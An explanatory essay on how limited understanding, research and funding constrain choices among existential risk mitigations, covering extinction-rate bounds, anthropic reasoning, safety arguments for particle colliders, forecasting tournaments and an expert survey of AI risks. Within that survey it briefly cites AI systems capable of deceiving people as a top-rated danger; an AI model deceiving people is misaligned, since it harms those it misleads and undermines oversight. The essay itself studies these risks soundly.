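# How limits of understanding, research and funding constrain the choice of existential risk mitigation

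## What it means to choose a way of reducing existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests). Governments, foundations and individual donors can act on most of these risks, but they cannot do everything, so they have to decide whether the next million dollars goes to tracking asteroids, storing food, watching for new viruses or something else. These are all forms of mitigation, meaning measures that make a catastrophe less likely, limit its spread, or help people survive and recover.

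The decision is hard to make well because people know little about how likely the catastrophes are, researchers have studied few of the measures against them, and for most of the field's history there was little money for research or for the measures themselves.

### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (one person, a community, or all of humanity and its successors) and by intensity. A harm is "endurable" if people can recover from it or cope with it, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently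 and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord did not mean that only humans matter, and he includes other animals and any species that might succeed ours in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*.

Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the probability was above zero given what was then known, and people can only choose based on the knowledge they have. The size of a risk therefore depends partly on what people know, so a good calculation can reduce it even if nothing physical changes.

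People disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Many use the term for extinction alone, and *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks this definition is both too broad and too narrow. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) counts extinction as a catastrophe only if it is premature. A nuclear war that left a small population at subsistence level for ever, or a world dictatorship that never fell, could be similarly bad even though people survived.

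The difficulty then lies in the word "permanent". Suppose a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI. If an existential catastrophe means value actually lost, the dictatorship's subjects could not be certain that one had happened, because it might not last. Greaves therefore leans towards defining an existential catastrophe by expected value, as an event that sharply lowers the probability-weighted average of how well the future might go. On her reading, "potential", properly understood, amounts to the same thing.

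Some of the disagreement is about ethics, and no definition will settle it. If the lives of people not yet born count in full, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people and leaves the rest to recover. The lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann instead holds that a disaster is bad because it harms the people alive when it happens. Beard and Torres (2024) explain in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that, on this view, the large difference in badness between existential and lesser catastrophes disappears. Two donors who agree on the facts could rank the same grants in opposite orders because of this ethical difference alone.

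A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a global scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. Existential risks are the extreme case. There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, lists thresholds of 10 million deaths, 10% of the world's population and 25% of it. With about eight billion people alive, the second threshold is about eighty times the first. By the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population at the time, which is far above the first threshold but well below the second. Sundaram and Mani rightly call the lower two thresholds arbitrary, but the choice affects what researchers can study. Those who use the 10-million threshold can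 learn from twentieth-century catastrophes, while those who use the 10% threshold have very little to learn from besides the Black Death.

### From warnings to a field

Beard and Torres treat scientists' early warnings of global catastrophe as the prehistory of existential risk studies. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their study of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. These scientists tended to focus on how one trigger could lead to one disaster, and their preferred way of reducing the risk was to remove the trigger. They often opposed civil defence and similar protection, partly because they doubted it would work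 and partly because they feared it would weaken the case for controlling the weapons.

Beard and Torres divide the field proper into three waves and place themselves in the third. Bostrom's 2002 paper opened the first wave, which combined the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being with the transhumanist aim of taking humanity beyond its biological limits. This wave treated every route to disaster as part of one problem. Bostrom derived a single rule from this approach, which was to choose whatever maximises the probability that no existential disaster occurs.

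The second wave grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Its members ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, multiplied the probabilities of outcomes by their value, and brought in substantial funding. In the third wave, disaster researchers, earth scientists and policy scholars studied how food, trade, health and political systems fail together. No wave replaced the one before it, and researchers from the second and third still work alongside each other but differ on what to fund.

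### Where a measure can act

The third wave took much of its vocabulary from disaster studies. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published in 2018) describes risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the event or process that could start a catastrophe. Vulnerability is how easily it can harm people and their systems, and exposure is how much of humanity it can reach. A major earthquake endangers a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can fail in a shock of that size. In a supervolcanic eruption, the exposure is the dimming of sunlight over farmland around the world, and the vulnerability is agriculture's dependence on that light.

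Nobody can fill in the product with reliable numbers, but it widens the range of options for mitigation. Sundaram and Mani cite work on places where volcanoes stand close to busy shipping lanes and submarine cables, so that an eruption well below the "super" class could do worldwide damage. Moving a cable is then a form of mitigation, even though it does not prevent the eruption. Liu and colleagues concede that for a few hazards the other two terms hardly matter. If a physics experiment made this part of the universe uninhabitable, sturdier institutions would not help.

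A second way to sort measures is by when they act. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence:

- Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth and engineers deflect it.
- Response keeps a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. Health workers detect an epidemic while it is small enough to contain.
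- Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Food stores and shelters carry some people through.

Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe happens, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. If each is 1 in 10, *p* is 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of them halves *p*. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare measures by the proportion of a probability they remove. A cut of five percentage points halves a probability of 10% but reduces a probability of 95% by only one-nineteenth.

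A large asteroid's effects would be global almost as soon as it struck, so *g* is close to 1 and little can be done to lower it. Money for this risk is therefore better spent on prevention and resilience. For hazards that every layer has a fair chance of stopping, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This advice holds only for a fairly large budget. A small budget may run out before the cheap improvements in one layer do, in which case it does the most good if spent on a single layer. A shortage of money can therefore change which measure is best, as well as how much of it a funder can buy.

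### The basic comparison

Put together, these pieces give a simple way to compare two measures:

risk removed per dollar = probability of the catastrophe × proportion of that probability removed ÷ cost

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per decade, and a programme costing $50 million over the decade would cut that probability by a tenth. This is an absolute reduction of 1 in 10,000, or 2 in a million for each $1 million spent.

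Now suppose, more realistically, that the probability and the proportion removed are uncertain. The highest possible probability is 100 times the lowest, and the highest possible proportion removed is ten times the lowest. The cost is still $50 million.

| | Probability per decade | Proportion removed | Risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | about 3% | about 6 in 100 million |
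| Central | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2 in a million |
| High | 1 in 100 | about 32% | about 6 in 100,000 |

The highest answer is 1,000 times the lowest. Halving a programme's price only doubles its value for money, so negotiating over the budget matters much less than this difference.

The answer reaches the ends of the thousandfold range only if both guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, and each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the answer spans a factor of about 170, which is still wide enough to change a ranking. If a rival programme against another hazard is just as uncertain and its central estimate is ten times worse, it has roughly a one-in-seven chance of being more cost-effective on the same assumptions.

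Uncertainty about how likely a catastrophe is affects some choices more than others. When two programmes address the same hazard, the probability of the catastrophe is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. A donor choosing between two methods of deflecting asteroids therefore hardly needs to know how often asteroids strike, but would need to know it to choose between work on asteroids and work on pandemics. Some measures also reduce the risk from several hazards. Food stores would help after an impact, an eruption or a nuclear war, so a fair estimate has to add up the risk they remove from each.

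### Understanding, research and funding

Understanding is what people know, including how probable a catastrophe is and what a measure would do about it. Research is the work that produces this knowledge. Funding pays for both research and mitigation, but the cases show that a lack of research or understanding is not always due to a lack of money.

Liu and colleagues list a number of gaps in humanity's defences, and the gaps have different causes. There is no warning system for supervolcanoes because the technology does not exist. A donor with a billion dollars to spend could not buy one this year; the money could only start the research. Asteroid defence was in the opposite position when they wrote. Engineers had the technology and nobody had deployed it, so the missing piece was a decision to pay for the system and build it. (NASA has since shown that deflection can work, by changing a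 small asteroid's orbit with a spacecraft in 2022.)

Scientists understand fairly well how dust or soot in the upper atmosphere would cause crops to fail. But Liu and colleagues find that public investment in developing foods to replace those crops is lacking. Research on such foods is scarce as a result.

A risk can also be poorly understood despite plenty of research. Public health and biosecurity are mature fields, and Sundaram and Mani think this is probably why biological risks have the best-developed definition of any global catastrophic risk. Yet they also observe that Ord gives a probability for an existential catastrophe from a pandemic without explaining how a disease would kill everyone, or what else would have to fail for that to happen. The large body of work on ordinary outbreaks does not explain this either.

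Lack of political will is a separate obstacle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that governments may not use a known solution because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Ord, quoted in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), argued that societies stop investing in their defences once memories of the last disaster fade, and that this left them vulnerable to COVID-19 even though experts had predicted such an event.

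The clearest case is a danger that a government accepts deliberately. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, even though the warning systems can be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability that the state maintains on purpose, accepting some risk of accidental war in exchange for readiness and deterrence. Another study or a larger grant might help persuade officials to take the missiles off alert, but the decision would still be theirs. Will and funding are harder to tell apart where governments provide most of the money, because a parliament that does not care about a risk will not vote money for it. A private foundation can pay for research on replacement foods when a government does not, but it cannot take missiles off alert.

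## Why the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to estimate

Anyone comparing measures against two different hazards needs to know roughly how likely each catastrophe is. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Human extinction has never happened, so people have to estimate its likelihood from how long humanity has already lasted, from a scientific calculation, or from somebody's considered guess.

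### What humanity's survival shows

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards killed off species like ours at a high rate, humans would probably not have lasted this long, so their survival puts a ceiling on the rate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out where the ceiling lies. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, which makes the probability of surviving *t* years

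P(survival for *t* years) = e^(−μ*t*)

If the chance of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about one chance in a million of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had one chance in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat rates above 1 in 14,000 as all but impossible and rates above 1 in 87,000 as unlikely. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival drops to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

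This method is useful because it does not require a list of hazards. The ceiling covers asteroids, eruptions, exploding stars and any natural danger that no one has thought of yet. It also agrees with other evidence. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well under the ceiling, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres evidently do not kill everyone, so they can be frequent without contradicting the ceiling. A recent study put them at one every 17,000 years, which is nearly as often as the loosest ceiling allows for extinction from all natural causes together and far more often than the stricter ones do. The largest eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

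The ceiling holds only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, which excludes the ones that worry most researchers. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. With 81 years in the same formula, the one-in-ten standard rules out only rates above about 2.8% a year. At that rate humanity would have about a 6% chance of surviving the next century, so eight decades without extinction don't rule out a very high risk. The records for engineered pathogens and advanced AI are even shorter.

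Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nonetheless conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious ceiling for natural risk. That one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they admit that this part of their case is far more speculative.

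The ceiling is more useful for checking claims about natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Air travel, for example, can spread a new disease further than it would once have gone. Someone who thinks such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year may be right, but has to defend the claim that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least fourteenfold.

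### The anthropic shadow

If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to examine the record of past catastrophes, so everyone who examines it finds that their ancestors survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the most destructive natural hazards. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that no living person could have discovered.

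Their example is a giant eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, which humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Picture 100 planets like Earth. On 50 there is no eruption. On the other 50 there is one, and people survive on five. That leaves 55 planets with anyone on them, and on only five of these, or 1 in 11, do people find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. In general the factor is

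(1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*

where *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* the chance of surviving it. As *Q* approaches zero the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the problem affects asteroid impacts, very large eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that scientists estimate these from traces on Earth.

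Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this worry undermines their ceiling on the extinction rate. They added a further step to the model, the point at which a species can study its own past, and tried several assumptions about how long that step takes. When the step depends on a single chance event, their most cautious ceiling rises by a factor of at most about 1.2, and the looser ones by less than 2. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, so a past of 200,000 years would still be surprising. The ceiling fails only if science takes close to 200,000 years to develop and has almost no chance of developing sooner, which they find implausible.

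The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that even this correction is unnecessary. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill learns that eruptions have struck Earth in a certain fraction of past generations and that none was fatal. If the record is long, she should put the chance of an eruption close to that fraction, just as she would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

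Thomas traces the factor of 5.5 to base-rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring how likely something was before the latest evidence. The calculation assumes a chance of 1 in 2 and works out what survivors would see, whereas real people know what they see and want to estimate the chance. If they find one eruption in eleven periods, that history, with exactly one eruption that people survived, is about 72 times more probable if the chance per period is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. Under the higher chance, there would almost certainly have been more eruptions and one of them would have been fatal. Survival is therefore evidence that the rate is low, and this cancels the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

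The same reply applies to the survival ceiling. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans had become able to study their past, then measured how much evidence 200,000 years of survival added. But humans had to survive to become able to study anything. When Thomas counts that survival as evidence too, the correction disappears, leaving the original ceiling.

Some disagreement remains about how people should reason from their own existence. In the discussion under Eli Rose's 2024 post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter named Trammell considered a case where the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 36% under both of the leading theories, just as it would after a year without rain if the risk were of rain. Lukas Finnveden replied that with two planets one of the theories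 gives 38.5%. They eventually agreed that a large anthropic shadow would require people to compare themselves with an oddly chosen group of observers, which neither had seen anyone defend. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) studies the related question of how common life is in the universe, and also finds that the choice of comparison group makes no substantive difference as long as the group is large enough.

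Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. Thomas's argument against the shadow seems stronger. The dispute matters little for choosing between grants, because it concerns natural hazards, and their risk over a single century would be small even if it were ten times higher than estimated.

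### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some hazards have no useful record but can be assessed from theory. For example, physicists can calculate the probability that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, and their estimates tend to be extremely small. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why nobody should take such an estimate at face value.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument in the safety report is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the catastrophe could happen in either case. The probability of a sound argument followed by a catastrophe is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability of an unsound argument followed by a catastrophe has the same form. Adding the two gives

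P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose it puts this at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Because the reported figure makes up only about 1% of the total risk, refining it to 1 in a trillion would barely change the total.

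To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is a minimum for the share that are flawed. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Errors can also come from the model or theory behind a calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.

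If the reported probability is 30%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher, but a reported 1 in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. For the same reason, the formula makes little difference to larger estimates, where the flaw term might turn 10% into 10.001%.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for this chance in their illustration, rather than the 1 in 10,000 in the example above, so their total is 1 in a million. Nobody has data that would settle which figure is better. The formula therefore works well for showing that a tiny estimate is unjustified, but it doesn't work well for finding a replacement. People could misuse it to make anything look dangerous, since no one can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues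 answer that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. An earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, had raised fears of "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument took about 30 steps and relied on cosmic rays having always caused similar collisions in space without visible disaster. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

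The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that its safety case had a gap. The safety case used the Earth's survival as evidence, but any observers would find their planet intact, they argued. They revised the calculation to allow for this and still got a risk under 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues present the gap as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the original reasoning was sound on this point and the correction was wrong. In either case, capable people published a faulty argument about whether an experiment could destroy the world, and it took years for anyone to notice.

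Critics of the Large Hadron Collider worried more about black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. First, several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would decay at once. Second, a stable one would be dangerous only if it could shed its electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests it could not. Third, if it could, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, and those stars would have died far younger than the ones astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because independent arguments are unlikely to all be wrong.

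If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of it destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a figure that low and wanted further analysis before the collider ran. A physicist could fairly reply that even if the safety case were flawed, the collider could produce dangerous black holes only if several speculative ideas in physics were also true. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but that outcome was nearly certain whether the risk was 1 in a billion or 1 in 10,000, so it does not show who was right.

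### Asking people

There is no long record or settled theory of AI takeovers or engineered pandemics, so most published probability estimates for them come from judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such estimates from people. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

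Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and then debated and revised them in teams. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, they offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The following medians come mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it.

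| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about two for catastrophe, six for extinction and eight for extinction from AI. Part of the disagreement over AI was about how fast the technology would develop. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI when the organisers asked them to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070.

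Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had changed the other's views much, even though participants could earn money by persuading people. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when they will not soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

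Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed slow written exchanges among people who barely knew each other. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction may be more likely to spend months forecasting it, which could have raised the expert median.

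How the question is asked may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was about 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The tournament did not test for this effect. A member of the institute's staff expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but the effect in the public survey was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

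The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individuals in both did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

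Participants made their largest errors about technology. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

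The more accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction, so others cannot simply defer to them. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The experts' better record on AI progress does not prove them right about AI risk, since a technology can advance quickly without killing anyone. But it does make the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% look dated. They gave it in October 2022, when they expected much slower progress than what followed, and they had said that faster progress would raise it.

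Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated these problems before the tournament began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* warned that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 may never get the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get every day.

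### No best method

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods behind them by four standards: rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with little money, and value for communication and policy. They found that each method had its own strengths and concluded that none was uniquely best. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, had earlier written that none of the estimates then in circulation came from a rigorous method suited to the task.

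Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, replied to the review by Beard, Rowe and Fox in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020). He argues that nobody can separate the probability of a catastrophe from its severity. For example, the chance of a nuclear war is easier to estimate than the chance of a nuclear war that ends civilisation. Baum adds that much better analysis would require large investments, and that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible. In their answer, which they summarised on a forum page about Baum's paper, Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but think the field could easily improve on both. They also point out that "existential catastrophe" can be partly a value judgement, which no method of measurement can remove.

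The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. A field that often relies on informal guesses can become more rigorous with little effort at first, but further gains take much more. Baum's most useful advice is to design analyses to support decisions, since a very poor estimate can still be good enough for the choice somebody has to make.

### How much harm a bad number does

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes that cost the same. Suppose also that each would reduce the risk it targets by the same proportion, a generous assumption given how little people know about how well such measures work. The foundation's choice then depends only on how probable each catastrophe is.

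Suppose the foundation is choosing between a programme to address extinction from AI and one to address extinction from asteroids. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, according to figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite. Even if every such impact killed everyone, the chance of extinction this way between 2022 and 2100 would be about 1 in 77,000. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI is about 1 in 260, the lower of the tournament's two medians. If that estimate were a hundred times too high, the chance would be 1 in 26,000, still about three times the figure for asteroids, so the foundation would choose the AI programme either way.

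The tournament gives a real example of this. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. They agreed less on how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. In the tournament's final survey, superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear risk.

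Suppose one of the two programmes addresses nuclear war and the other engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 are 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so the nuclear programme looks about seven times better. If they underestimated the pathogen risk a hundredfold, the true figure is 1% and the pathogen programme is more than thirteen times better. An error that large is plausible. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 0.1% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pathogens. His figures include catastrophes that leave survivors, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a foundation that trusts Ord's estimates over the superforecasters' will fund the pathogen programme instead of the nuclear one.

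A foundation that does not know whose estimates to trust can still compare how much risk reduction it would lose by trusting the wrong ones. Suppose each programme would remove 1% of the risk it targets. If the superforecasters are right, choosing the pathogen programme over the nuclear war programme would lose about 6 in a million of risk reduction. If Ord is right, the opposite choice would lose about 290 in a million. A foundation that wants the largest expected reduction should therefore choose the pathogen programme if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that Ord's figures are right.

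This makes the decision easier, but it lets anyone with an alarming enough estimate determine where the money goes, unless people have good reason to dismiss that estimate almost completely. High estimates therefore need the most checking, and Ord gives his figure for pandemics, as Sundaram and Mani complained, without explaining how a disease would kill everyone.

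## Why it is hard to know what a measure would achieve

The comparison between the nuclear and pathogen programmes assumed that each would remove the same proportion of the risk it targets. Real programmes may remove very different proportions, and we cannot tell how much a programme would remove from the size of the risk alone. A foundation certain that engineered pathogens were the greatest danger would still have to choose between vaccines, protective equipment, surveillance and limits on laboratory work.

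### A ranking of dangers from AI

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

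For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, covering the five years to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than an existential catastrophe. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

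Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI systems with dangerous capabilities (such as deceiving people or designing weapons), competition between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The experts' average estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome varied more.

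| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is hard to interpret, though it appears to give the number a funder needs. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigation short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Readers also cannot tell from the study whether a large fall means that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already begun, or just that a high number has further to fall.

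Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work, which ones anyone should adopt, or how easy each risk is to reduce. They suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions. A funder can learn from their survey that experts expect some set of policies to more than halve the danger from competition, but cannot learn which policies would do so.

### Finding more measures to choose from

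People can only compare measures they have thought of. A list of hazards mostly suggests ways to stop each hazard. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) instead describes each scenario by the critical systems it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it.

The critical systems include the climate, the human body, ecosystems and society's technology. Damage can spread through air and water, through human-built networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and malicious software. Prevention can fail because of one person's bias, distrust between people, a badly run institution, or the lack of any institution responsible for the problem.

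An engineered pandemic, for example, would damage human bodies, and then the food and power systems that need healthy workers. The pathogen would spread by copying itself and by travelling on aircraft. People might fail to stop it because the first government to detect it kept quiet for fear of trade bans. This description suggests not only vaccines but also protective equipment for power station staff, plans for closing borders, and compensation for countries that report outbreaks early.

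The classification also shows why food stores would help after an asteroid impact, a huge eruption or a nuclear war, since all three could ruin harvests by filling the upper atmosphere with particles.

Liu and colleagues start from society's vulnerabilities, including those not yet linked to any known hazard, and sort them by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food. Some exist because nobody has acted to remove them, and others are side effects of something useful, such as the low reserves in efficient supply chains. Governments maintain a few on purpose, for example by keeping missiles ready to launch. Liu and colleagues warn that focusing on one spectacular hazard after another may leave society more fragile overall.

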